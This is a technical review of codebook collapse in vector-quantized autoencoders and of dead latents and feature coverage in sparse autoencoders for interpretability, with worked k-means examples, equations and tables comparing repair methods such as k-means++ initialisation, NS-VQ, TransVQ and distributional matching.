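# Codebook collapse and complete coverage in interpretability dictionaries

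## Codebooks, clusters and sparse dictionaries

Vector quantization is a lossy compression method that replaces each input with the nearest vector in a finite list, called a codebook. Engineers have long used it in signal processing, and since 2017 neural networks have also used it to turn images and sound into discrete symbols. After training, the quantizer in these networks often selects only part of its codebook, a well-known defect called codebook collapse.

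A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each internal state of the larger network from a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. The autoencoder's learned units, called latents, can fail much as code vectors do. Some never activate, and researchers call these dead.

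Given this similarity, fixes for codebook collapse might also help dictionaries. How much they help depends on how much structure the two share and on what users want from each. Even a dictionary that uses all its latents may have none for something the larger network represents.

### K-means and vector quantization

K-means clustering is the simplest case. Given data points $x_1,\dots,x_N$, it looks for $K$ centres $c_k$ and $K$ regions $R_k$ that make this sum small:

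$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{x_r\in R_k}\|x_r-c_k\|^2 .$$

The usual algorithm alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving every centre to the average of its points. Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances, so the algorithm converges, though not always to the best solution. If a centre attracts no points, its average is undefined, and the plain algorithm doesn't specify what to do with it.

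Vector quantization uses the cluster centres as a code. To store a vector $x$, the quantizer keeps only the index of the nearest code vector, $q(x)=\arg\min_k\|x-c_k\|$. The index takes $\log_2 K$ bits for a codebook of $K$ vectors, or 16 bits when $K$ is 65,536, however many dimensions $x$ has. The resulting error, measured as the average of $\|x-c_{q(x)}\|^2$, is called the distortion.

### The vector-quantized autoencoder

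In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, a neural network with a quantizer in the middle. An encoder turns an input $x$ into a vector $z_e$, the quantizer replaces $z_e$ with the nearest code vector $z_q=c_k$, and a decoder rebuilds the input from $z_q$. In one experiment, the encoder reduced a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels to a 32 by 32 grid, with one of 512 code vectors at each position. The grid takes about 43 times fewer bits than the picture.

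Networks of this kind learn by gradient descent, and the quantizer gets in the way. A small change in $z_e$ usually leaves the choice of code vector as it was and now and then flips it, so there is no useful derivative to pass back. The remedy is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at $z_q$ to $z_e$ as if the quantizer were not there. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, write it in one line:

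$$z_q = z_e+\mathrm{sg}[\,c_k-z_e\,].$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its argument unchanged on the forward pass and has derivative zero on the backward pass. The two copies of $z_e$ therefore cancel on the forward pass, leaving $c_k$, while only the first $z_e$ contributes to the backward pass, with derivative one. The resulting gradients are biased, as *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes, but they work in practice. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for smooth losses, the squared error in the copied gradient is at most on the order of $\|z_e-z_q\|^2$. The copied gradient is therefore more accurate when encoder outputs are close to their code vectors.

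Copying the gradient also bypasses the codebook, which would learn nothing from the reconstruction error alone. The training objective therefore has three terms (here with the signs arranged so that training minimises the whole):

$$L=-\log p(x\mid z_q)\;+\;\|\mathrm{sg}[z_e]-c_k\|^2\;+\;\beta\,\|z_e-\mathrm{sg}[c_k]\|^2 .$$

The reconstruction term trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The codebook term moves the selected code vector toward the encoder's output. Over many inputs, this term is smallest when the code vector is the mean of the outputs assigned to it, as in the averaging step of k-means. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output toward the code vector. According to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019), training can diverge without this term as the encoder's outputs grow without bound.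 *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) adds that the term keeps the copied gradient accurate. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta=0.25$ and saw no change in their results for values between 0.1 and 2.0. Later experiments also examine how the term affects collapse.

Only the selected $c_k$ appears in this objective. Every other code vector receives a gradient of exactly zero on that input.

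### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Interpretability researchers start from a network that is already trained. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of one), each layer produces an activation vector $x\in\mathbb{R}^d$. The individual coordinates of this vector, called neurons, seldom have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

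One explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when each feature is rarely present. In symbols, with $m$ features and $m$ larger than $d$,

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero on any one token.

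Two features stored in one dimension show why rarity matters. Their strengths, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are zero or positive, and the dimension stores $h=a_1-a_2$. If the two features almost never occur together, a positive $h$ gives the strength of the first and a negative $h$ that of the second. A decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly. By comparison, every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

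A sparse autoencoder tries to find the directions $f_i$ from the activations alone. Its encoder computes a strength for each of $n$ latents, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_j d_j .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and the vectors $d_j$ form the dictionary. Training minimises

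$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j| ,$$

a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that makes activity costly. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with 8 billion activation vectors for training and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They preferred the simple one-pass encoder to stronger iterative solvers partly because a solver might recover structure that the network itself has no means of reading.

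As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every strength, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a rule called TopK, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly and training minimises only the reconstruction error.

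Neither objective contains the true directions $f_i$. The researcher chooses the dictionary size $n$, while the number of features $m$ in a trained model is unknown. Shi and colleagues therefore speak of "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the network itself represents, as we do here.

### A quantizer as a dictionary with one active entry

*Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) treats vector quantization as the extreme case of sparse coding, in which each input is represented by a single dictionary column with coefficient one. Finding the best sparse code is NP-hard in general, but in this case it only requires finding the column nearest the input.

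The correspondence reaches down to the encoder. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|x-d_j\|^2=\|x\|^2-2\Big(d_j\cdot x-\tfrac12\|d_j\|^2\Big).$$

Since $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every $j$, the nearest direction is the one with the largest value of $d_j\cdot x-\tfrac12\|d_j\|^2$. Finding it takes a linear map plus an offset, followed by selecting the largest value. A vector quantizer is thus a TopK autoencoder with $k=1$ and $b=0$, where the encoder weights equal the dictionary, the encoder offsets are $-\tfrac12\|d_j\|^2$, and the encoder outputs 1 in place of the largest value.

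*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. Any TopK autoencoder divides the space of activations into cells according to which $k$ latents it selects, and these cells form a weighted variant of the nearest-centre map in k-means. Within a cell, the output varies linearly with the input, whereas k-means gives one fixed point. If the output is held constant within each cell, the training loss becomes the k-means objective. A codebook of 4,096 vectors has 4,096 cells, while a TopK dictionary of the same size with $k=2$ has up to 8,386,560, one for each pair of latents.

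So the kinship is exact at one end, but two departures from it matter for everything that follows.

In a sparse dictionary, several latents fire at once, so each describes only part of an input, whereas a code vector has to describe the whole input by itself. If a feature has no latent of its own, a sum of other latents may still approximate it, and the reconstruction error may then barely increase.

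The model being studied also normally stays fixed while the dictionary trains. In a VQ-VAE, the vectors to be quantized come from an encoder that is still training. Lu and colleagues argue that this movement is the root cause of collapse, because an update to the encoder can move its outputs away from the code vectors that used to represent them. A sparse autoencoder's encoder also changes during training, but the activations it has to reconstruct do not, so a repair that helps code vectors follow shifting encoder outputs may help a dictionary much less.

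### Utilization, and what "dead" means

Utilization is the share of entries that are in use. For a dictionary of $n$ latents and a sample $S$ of tokens,

$$U_S=\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{\,j: z_j(x)>0 \text{ for some } x\in S\,\big\}\Big| .$$

For a codebook, the condition becomes $q(x)=j$. Latents outside the set are dead, and the subscript $S$ is needed because whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) defines a dead latent as one that never activates on any input, which no finite test can confirm. In practice, Gao and colleagues treat a latent as dead if it does not activate in 10 million tokens, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts latents that never activate on its evaluation set.

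Whether a latent looks dead can depend on the size of the sample. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from token to token, it fails to fire on any of $N$ tokens with probability $(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$. A latent that fires on one token in a million looks dead in about 90 per cent of samples of 100,000 tokens, in 37 per cent of samples of a million, and almost never in samples of 10 million. Real dictionaries have many latents rare enough for this to matter. In a replication printed with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda found no dead latents in his dictionary, but more than half of them fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. A death rate is therefore hard to interpret without its token count, and rates with different token counts are not comparable. The choice of text also matters, since a latent for Korean will look dead on a sample of English.

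### Coverage

Coverage turns the question round and counts features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, score each true feature by the cosine similarity between its direction and the closest dictionary direction, and report how many exceed 0.8. Written as a share, with threshold $\tau$,

$$C_\tau=\frac{1}{m}\,\Big|\big\{\,i:\max_j \cos(f_i,d_j)\ge\tau\,\big\}\Big| .$$

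This works on artificial data, where the experimenter made the $f_i$. It compares only directions, so a dead latent that happens to point in the right direction counts as a match unless one restricts the maximum to live latents.

For a real network, nobody has the list of $f_i$, so researchers substitute their own. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models trained on chess and Othello transcripts, where one can list properties such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property, they take the latent that predicts it best, compute its F1 score (which is high only if the latent fires on most of the right positions and few wrong ones), and average the scores over the list. They concede that the result is sensitive to the researchers' preconceptions. The measure also evaluates each latent separately,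 as *From States to Dynamics* (2026) stresses when reusing it, so a property that several latents track only jointly scores poorly.

The rule for deciding when a unit matches a class needs as much care as the list of classes. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts how many of 159 map classes at least one unit can distinguish with a score of 0.60 or higher, where 0.50 is chance. The sparse autoencoders covered 111 to 146 classes, but the embedding's raw coordinates covered 151 without any dictionary. Passing such a low threshold is therefore weak evidence that a class has its own dictionary entry.

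Higher utilization raises the maximum possible coverage but does not determine actual coverage. If every live latent matches at most one feature, and dead latents are not counted, coverage cannot exceed $U_S\,n/m$. A dictionary of 4,096 latents, all of them live, therefore covers at most a tenth of a model with 40,960 features, and it may cover far less because several latents can respond to variants of the same feature. Dead latents waste capacity, but a dictionary with nine dead latents out of ten could still have complete coverage of a model with few enough features.

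That gap hardly matters to a compression engineer, who cares about the quality of the rebuilt image at a given number of bits, not about which vector stands for what. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and when perfect reconstruction is out of reach, a codebook with the least possible distortion uses all its vectors. The intuition is that an idle vector could always split some occupied region and lower the error. Low utilization is therefore a symptom worth watching for, but full utilization does not guarantee low distortion. In their comparison of 13 quantizers on ImageNet photographs, one with 100 per cent utilization had a distortion of 0.272, while another with 65.5 per cent had 0.217. Image quality followed distortion almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.996 with a standard measure of image error) and utilization much less closely ($-0.540$).

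An interpreter wants the entries themselves, in order to monitor a network for a particular feature or change its behaviour by altering one. Good reconstruction does not guarantee useful entries. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could place a latent at every point of the space and reconstruct perfectly, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". High utilization does not guarantee useful entries either, as Shi and colleagues point out about the largest dictionary from Gao's team, in which only 7 per cent of latents were dead. If the feature an interpreter is looking for has no latent, the dictionary cannot be used to monitor that feature, however well it reconstructs everything else.

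## Theory of why code vectors go unused

Since only the selected code vector receives a gradient, the update rule for an input $x$ and a step size $\eta$ is

$$c_k\;\leftarrow\;\begin{cases}c_k+\eta\,(x-c_k) & \text{if } k=q(x),\\ c_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each code vector has a cell, the region of space that is nearer to it than to any other code vector. If no input falls in the cell, the rule does not move the code vector. It comes back into use only if its neighbours happen to move away or inputs move into its cell. K-means behaves the same way when the software leaves an empty cluster's centre in place.

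Researchers agree on this but disagree about what empties the cells. In one account, the cause is the encoder, whose outputs keep moving during training. In the other, it is a codebook whose vectors are distributed differently from the inputs.

### Six points and three centres

Six points on a line, at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, form three pairs. The three centres that minimise the total squared error are 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5, which give an error of 1.5.

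If k-means now starts with centres at 0.5, 10.5 and 40, the points 20 and 21 are nearer to 10.5 than to 40, so the middle centre takes four points and moves to their mean, 15.5. Nothing changes after that. The point 21 is 5.5 away from the middle centre and 19 away from the third, so the third stays empty permanently. If the third centre had started between 21 and 31.5, it would have taken the point 21 in the first round and settled at 20.5 by the second.

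Centres at 0, 1 and 15.5 are also stable. Each is the mean of the points nearest to it, so neither step of the algorithm changes anything.

| Centres at rest | Centres in use | Pairs with a centre of their own | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 10.5, 20.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5, 15.5, 40 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 101.5 |
| 0, 1, 15.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 101 |

The last two rows differ almost only in utilization. In the third row, two centres share the first pair, and the remaining centre sits between the other two pairs, 4.5 away from the nearest point. All three centres are used, but coverage is no better than in the second row. Resetting the idle centre in the second row to point 0 or 1 leads the algorithm to this state.

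Fang and colleagues construct a quantizer that uses every code but does not reach the minimum distortion, which proves that full code use does not guarantee an optimal codebook. They also prove that an optimal codebook uses every vector, but training can end with a codebook that is far from optimal.

### Drift of the encoder

Lu and colleagues begin their argument from the most favourable case, a codebook that is already a k-means solution for the encoder's current outputs. Training then processes one input, $x_1$. The copied gradient changes the encoder's parameters $\theta$ by some $\Delta\theta$, and the code vector selected for $x_1$ moves toward its output. Next comes $x_2$, which belongs to a different cell. Its code vector has not moved, but its encoder output has:

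$$E_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x_2)\;\approx\;E_\theta(x_2)+J_\theta(x_2)\,\Delta\theta ,$$

where $J_\theta(x_2)$ is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters. If the shift carries the output across the border of its old cell, $x_2$ selects a different code vector and the old one misses its update. A code vector that loses all its inputs this way is dead.

The six points show the effect if the centres start at their best positions, 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5, and one encoder update moves every point up by 10, to 10, 11, 20, 21, 30 and 31. The first pair now selects the centre at 10.5, and the other four points select the one at 20.5, which moves to 25.5. The centre at 0.5 is permanently empty, and the error is again 101.5. If the points instead move one unit at a time, with the centres updated after each step, every centre keeps its pair. Whether a centre keeps its points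 depends on how far the outputs move between updates, relative to the width of the cells.

Lu and colleagues ran similar two-dimensional demonstrations with 1,500 points and 16 code vectors. In one, the cloud of points drifts toward a distant target, moving a tenth of the remaining distance with each batch. In others, it expands, shrinks or splits into opposite quadrants. The ordinary update leaves code vectors behind as the cloud moves.

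They contrast this with a frozen encoder. The expected step of the winner-only rule is then proportional to the downhill gradient of the distortion, and with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate the codebook converges to a point where

$$\int_{V_k}(x-c_k)\,dP(x)=0\quad\text{for every } k ,$$

with $V_k$ the cell of $c_k$ and $P$ the distribution of the inputs. For an occupied cell, this makes $c_k$ the mean of its inputs, as in k-means. An empty cell satisfies the equation wherever its code vector lies, however, so the centre at 40 passes too. The proof shows where training on fixed inputs comes to rest, and it does not rule out dead code vectors there.

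The drift account implies that larger batches should help, because more code vectors receive an update between one encoder step and the next. Lu and colleagues tested this on a standard VQ-VAE with 64 code vectors of 64 dimensions, and reconstructions improved consistently as the batch grew. They measured this with rFID, which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's activations on original and reconstructed images (lower is better). They did not plot utilization against batch size, and larger batches also give the encoder and decoder less noisy gradients, so the result is consistent with the drift account but does not confirm it. They also say that a batch containing the whole dataset would eliminate dead codes. The example of the shifted six points contradicts this, because every update there used all the data and a centre still died.

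### Two remedies for drift

NS-VQ, the first of their remedies, tries to move unselected code vectors along with the encoder. A gradient step on input $x_i$ changes the output for another input $x_j$ by approximately

$$\Delta E(x_j)\approx-\eta\,J_\theta(x_j)J_\theta(x_i)^{\top}g_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the output for $x_i$. The product of the two derivative matrices, called the neural tangent kernel, is too expensive to compute for every pair. Lu and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian function of distance, use code vectors in place of the outputs they have not yet seen, and finally replace the encoder's estimated movement with the plain gap between $E(x_i)$ and the code vector, because this worked better. An unselected code vector then moves by an amount proportional to

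$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|E(x_i)-c_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,\big(E(x_i)-c_k\big).$$

The last substitution weakens the link to the theory because the final rule contains no estimate of how the encoder moved. The rule pulls nearby code vectors toward the data whether or not there was any drift, so its success can't show that drift was the problem. It also has little effect on distant code vectors. With $2\sigma^2=1$, the initial setting in the experiments, the point at 21 would pull on the centre at 40 with a weight of $e^{-361}$.

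TransVQ, the other remedy, keeps a base codebook fixed and learns a function $P_\varphi$ that transforms it into the code vectors the model uses. Any change in $\varphi$ moves every code vector, including those that no input selected. An earlier method, SimVQ, does this with a linear map. Lu and colleagues object that a linear map generally cannot reach the k-means solution. In one dimension, for example, it multiplies every code vector by the same number, which can stretch the codebook but cannot rearrange it. They use a small transformer block instead, and the ordinary codebook loss is enough to train it.

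They compared the methods on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, training each model for 40 epochs. The table gives utilization and rFID for 64-dimensional code vectors.

| Method | 64 vectors: in use | rFID | 8,912 vectors: in use | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC | 66% | 24.41 | 0% (rounded) | 26.00 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 82% | 85.86 | 28% | 25.87 |
| VQGAN-EMA | 100% | 159.21 | 100% | 19.39 |
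| SimVQ | 100% | 23.40 | 100% | 14.37 |
| NS-VQ | 100% | 23.39 | 100% | 14.01 |
| TransVQ | 100% | 23.24 | 100% | 13.70 |

Both remedies keep the whole codebook in use, and with the large codebook they produce much better images than the three older quantizers at the top of the table. Their lead over SimVQ is small, and the table gives only one figure per setting, with no measure of spread over repeated runs. In a shorter trial on ImageNet, TransVQ again came first (rFID 0.432), while NS-VQ was slightly behind SimVQ (0.561 against 0.551). With 64 code vectors, VQGAN-EMA used them all but produced by far the worst images of any method.

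*NSVQ*, a follow-up from the same group (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), adds a feedback loop to this explanation. Code vectors that lag behind the encoder represent its outputs less well. The wider gap between the outputs and the code vectors makes the copied gradient less accurate, which can move the encoder further. The group had called drift the root cause of collapse in February, but by June they called it "a key driver".

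The follow-up's training schedule pulls nearby unselected code vectors along while the encoder is still training, and replaces idle ones. After ten epochs without a new low in the commitment loss, it freezes the encoder and trains only the codebook and decoder. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 65,536 code vectors, a plain VQGAN used 1.4 per cent of its codebook and had an rFID of 3.74. SimVQ used all of its codebook and reached 2.39, while the new schedule also used all of it and reached 2.10. Applying the same loss and freezing to SimVQ lowered its rFID to 2.19, although utilization slipped to 99.2 per cent. The schedule's improvements over SimVQ therefore did not come from using more code vectors.

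If k-means supplies the initial codebook anyway, one could train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it, and run k-means once at the end. In the February paper, Lu and colleagues left open whether joint training works better than this. They suspect that the quantizer improves the encoder during joint training by keeping it from copying its input, but they know of no study that tests this.

### Mismatch between codebook and inputs

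In the rival account, cells are empty because code vectors and inputs follow different distributions, which requires no movement. Fang, Guo and colleagues argue for this in *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) and at greater length in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026). The assignment step does not guarantee every cell an input, and the update step can only adjust cells that have inputs.

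Their simplest case involves no training. They scatter 10,000 inputs evenly over one disk and 400 code vectors over another of the same size. As the disks slide together until they coincide, utilization rises from 2 to 100 per cent and distortion falls from 1.19 to 0.05.

When the codebook and input disks share a centre but differ in size, the codebook with higher utilization can also have higher distortion. A codebook disk much smaller than the input disk gave 93.3 per cent utilization and a distortion of 0.36, while one much larger gave 45.3 per cent and 0.08. Nearly every code vector in the small disk receives some input, but inputs near the rim of the input disk are far from all of them. In the large disk, the outer code vectors are unused, but every input has an inner code vector close to it.

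Fang and colleagues therefore also report perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of inputs that select code vector $k$. It equals $K$ when all code vectors are equally busy and approaches 1 when one of them takes nearly everything. In one of their illustrations, all ten code vectors are in use and the perplexity is 1.02.

They prove that, for inputs filling a bounded region, a codebook drawn at random from some distribution achieves both full utilization and vanishing error in the limit exactly when that distribution covers the same region as the inputs. A classical theorem shows that, with very many code vectors, the best codebook has density proportional to $f^{\,d/(d+2)}$, where $f$ is the density of the inputs in $d$ dimensions. (Both papers print the exponent upside down, as $(d+2)/d$, which gives 3 instead of 1/3 in one dimension.) Since either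 version approaches 1 as $d$ grows, they treat an exact match as a good substitute for the optimum. In eight dimensions, which they use for several experiments, the exponent is 0.8. A region with a hundredth of another's input density should then have about a fortieth of its code-vector density, so exact matching gives rare inputs fewer code vectors than the optimum would.

To enforce the match, they add a penalty to the usual objective. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. If both are approximately Gaussian, the distance has a closed form:

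$$L_W=\sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)} .$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the mean and covariance of the encoder outputs, and $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ are those of the code vectors. The gradient of this term goes only to the codebook, where it reaches every code vector.

In one dimension the formula reduces to $\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation, so it can be tested on the six points. The best centres score 0.02, the codebook with the stranded centre scores 11.5, and the fully used codebook that merges two pairs scores 5.1. The penalty therefore detects the merged pairs, which utilization misses. It can still miss a poor codebook, because centres at about 4.7, 4.7 and 22.1 have the same mean and standard deviation as the data and score zero.

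On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the penalty kept every code vector in use at every codebook size. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the errors are pixel errors.

| Codebook size | Plain VQ: in use | Error | With matching: in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 51.7% (about 530) | 0.0125 | 100% | 0.0112 |
| 8,192 | 5.6% (about 460) | 0.0122 | 100% | 0.0099 |
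| 16,384 | 3.8% (about 620) | 0.0119 | 100% | 0.0093 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% (about 600) | 0.0118 | 100% | 0.0083 |

The plain quantizer uses roughly 500 or 600 code vectors whatever the size of the codebook. Its utilization falls almost entirely because the codebook grows, and its error hardly changes. With matching, additional code vectors reduce the error, but slowly. At a codebook size of 16,384, matching uses about 26 times as many code vectors as the plain quantizer, and its error is 22 per cent lower. On ImageNet, with a codebook of the same size, matching raised utilization from 2.5 to 100 per cent and lowered the error from 0.0294 to 0.0242.

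The comparison is confounded because the commitment weight $\beta$ was 1.0 for the baselines and 0.1 for the proposed method. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, given a sweep of the penalty's weight. On FFHQ with 16,384 code vectors, utilization was 3.8 per cent without the penalty, then 24.8, 52.3, 90.6 and 100 per cent as the penalty's weight rose from 0.00001 to 0.01 in tenfold steps.

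The Gaussian assumption limits the Wasserstein penalty. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *VQ-Transplant*, trained codebooks on artificial inputs that form two separate clumps. With the clumps furthest apart, the Wasserstein penalty kept only 34.8 per cent of the codebook in use. A codebook can match the mean and covariance of such data while many of its vectors lie in the empty space between the clumps. The maximum mean discrepancy, another penalty, compares distances between individual vectors and doesn't assume that the data have a particular shape. It kept 75.6 per cent of the codebook in use but required much more computation.

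### Frozen encoders and moving ones

Freezing the encoder should prevent collapse if drift is the root cause. If mismatch is the cause, code vectors should still go unused whenever the codebook starts far from the inputs.

In one experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the encoder and drew inputs from a fixed eight-dimensional Gaussian. They initialized 16,384 code vectors from a Gaussian centred on the origin. The existing quantizers did well when the inputs were also centred on the origin, but poorly when the inputs were centred five units away along every axis. In the second case, the version with the matching penalty still moved its code vectors to the data.

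*VQ-Transplant*, co-written by the first author of the matching papers, provides the same test on real images. It froze a trained image encoder and trained new codebooks on the encoder's outputs for two epochs. Plain vector quantization used 0.8 per cent of 16,384 code vectors and 0.2 per cent of 65,536, roughly 130 in both cases, with practically the same distortion (0.423 and 0.422). With the Wasserstein penalty, utilization exceeded 99 per cent and distortion fell to 0.231 and 0.201. Because the encoder was frozen, drift cannot have caused this collapse. The result is consistent with the theorem by Lu and colleagues, which allows empty cells, but contradicts their claim to have found the root cause. A sparse autoencoder resembles this frozen case, although dead latents have causes of their own.

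A codebook that closely matches the encoder's outputs at the start of training can stop matching them as the encoder changes. In *Representation Collapsing Problems in Vector Quantization*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2024) set the initial code vectors by k-means on the encoder's own outputs, so the codebook fitted them closely. But the encoder was untrained, and it squeezed artificial data with ten clusters into a narrow range with about five visible peaks. As training spread the outputs apart, the code vectors stayed bunched around a few of them.

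Pretraining the encoder without a quantizer before placing the code vectors spread them more evenly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ordinary model stopped improving at 4,096 code vectors, while the pretrained one kept improving with larger codebooks, though it was slightly worse with small ones. A close initial fit therefore does not ensure that code vectors stay in use if the codebook's inputs then move. Pretraining both reduces this movement and separates the encoder's outputs better at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

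After fitting new codebooks to a frozen encoder, *VQ-Transplant* also trained either the decoder alone or the encoder, codebook and decoder together for five more epochs. For a plain quantizer that encodes each picture at several resolutions, utilization of a 4,096-vector codebook was 38.2 per cent after decoder-only training and 26.4 per cent after joint training. With 8,192 vectors, it was 22.9 and 12.1 per cent. The lower utilization after joint training is consistent with drift, but the codebook also received five extra epochs of training, so the encoder's movement was not the only difference. A cleaner test would train the codebook equally long in both cases and vary only whether the encoder moves. Joint training produced better images despite the lower utilization, with an rFID of 1.07 for the 4,096-vector codebook, compared with 1.25 after decoder-only training.

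An experiment with the same frozen encoder showed the same problem as the centres at 0, 1 and 15.5, which were all used but badly placed. With 4,096 code vectors, a quantizer that updates its codebook by moving averages used 99.9 per cent of them and had a distortion of 0.321. The plain quantizer used only 38.2 per cent but had a lower distortion, 0.305. Both received identical inputs, so the difference comes from where the code vectors ended up.

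Together, these results indicate that the immediate cause is an empty cell, which either a bad start or a moving encoder can produce. *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* had combined the two ideas in 2023 as "internal codebook covariate shift", in which the encoder's outputs keep changing and become misaligned with the codebook. Its remedy gives all code vectors a shared, learned mean and scale, so an update from one selected vector also shifts the rest. NS-VQ, TransVQ and the matching penalty likewise send a training signal to code vectors that no input selected. This would help as much if the codebook started in the wrong place as if it fell behind the encoder, so the success of these remedies doesn't show which cause was at work.

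## Experiments on repairing vector-quantization codebooks

Training does not update an idle code vector until an input falls in its cell. Engineers can initialize the code vectors near inputs, move idle ones there later, change the losses and update rules, or tie the code vectors together so that they all move during training. Many experiments combine several of these repairs, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes.

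### Where the code vectors start

K-means usually starts from $K$ data points picked uniformly at random, so two centres can start in one cluster and none in another. In 2007, David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii proposed k-means++, which picks the starting centres one at a time. It draws the first uniformly from the data and each later one with probability

$$P(x)=\frac{D(x)^2}{\sum_{x'}D(x')^2},$$

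where $D(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest centre picked so far. Points far from every existing centre are therefore the likeliest to become the next one.

On the six points used earlier (0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21), k-means++ fails far less often than uniform picking. Of the 20 ways to pick three points as starting centres, k-means gets stuck from the four that include both points of an outer pair and one point of the middle pair. Uniform picking chooses one of these four 20 per cent of the time, and k-means++ about 0.25 per cent of the time.

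Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that, for any data set, the expected squared error of the starting centres chosen by k-means++ is at most $8(\ln K+2)$ times the smallest possible error. Running k-means from those centres cannot increase this error. The guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 105 for 65,536 centres. It also covers only the total error, so k-means++ may skip a small cluster close to a large one, because this adds little to the total. The guarantee assumes fixed data, but encoder outputs change during training.

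SoundStream, a neural audio compressor from 2021, set its initial code vectors by running k-means on early encoder outputs. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) used a simpler method in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, copying the encoder's outputs for random training images. Both methods fit the codebook to an encoder that has barely begun to train. The 2024 experiment by Zhao and colleagues showed how this fit can fail once the outputs spread out.

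One way around this is to train without the quantizer at first. Vali, Bäckström and Solin (2026) tested this in *DiVeQ*, using a quantizer that sends each input to a random point on the line between two neighbouring code vectors during training. In one version, the code vectors started as encoder outputs from the first batch. In the other, the network trained for two epochs without a quantizer, and each code vector then started as an average of recent outputs. The two versions gave similar images with small and medium codebooks, but the delayed start gave better images with the largest ones, of up to 2,048 vectors. With the immediate start, codebook use was still rising late in training, so the repair worked but took longer.

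In *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026) delayed quantization for much longer. They trained WavTokenizer, an audio model, as an ordinary autoencoder for the first 43 of its 100 epochs. They then ran k-means on the encoder's outputs to make the codebook and continued training with quantization, resetting idle vectors. The table compares this "warm-up" with training that quantizes from the start. PESQ is a standard measure of speech quality, where higher is better.

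| Codebook size | Immediate: in use | PESQ | Warm-up: in use | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100% | 2.34 | 100% | 2.28 |
| 8,192 | 16.9% | 2.18 | 100% | 2.43 |
| 16,384 | 8.4% | 2.21 | 100% | 2.51 |
| 65,536 | not run | not run | 99.7% | 2.63 |

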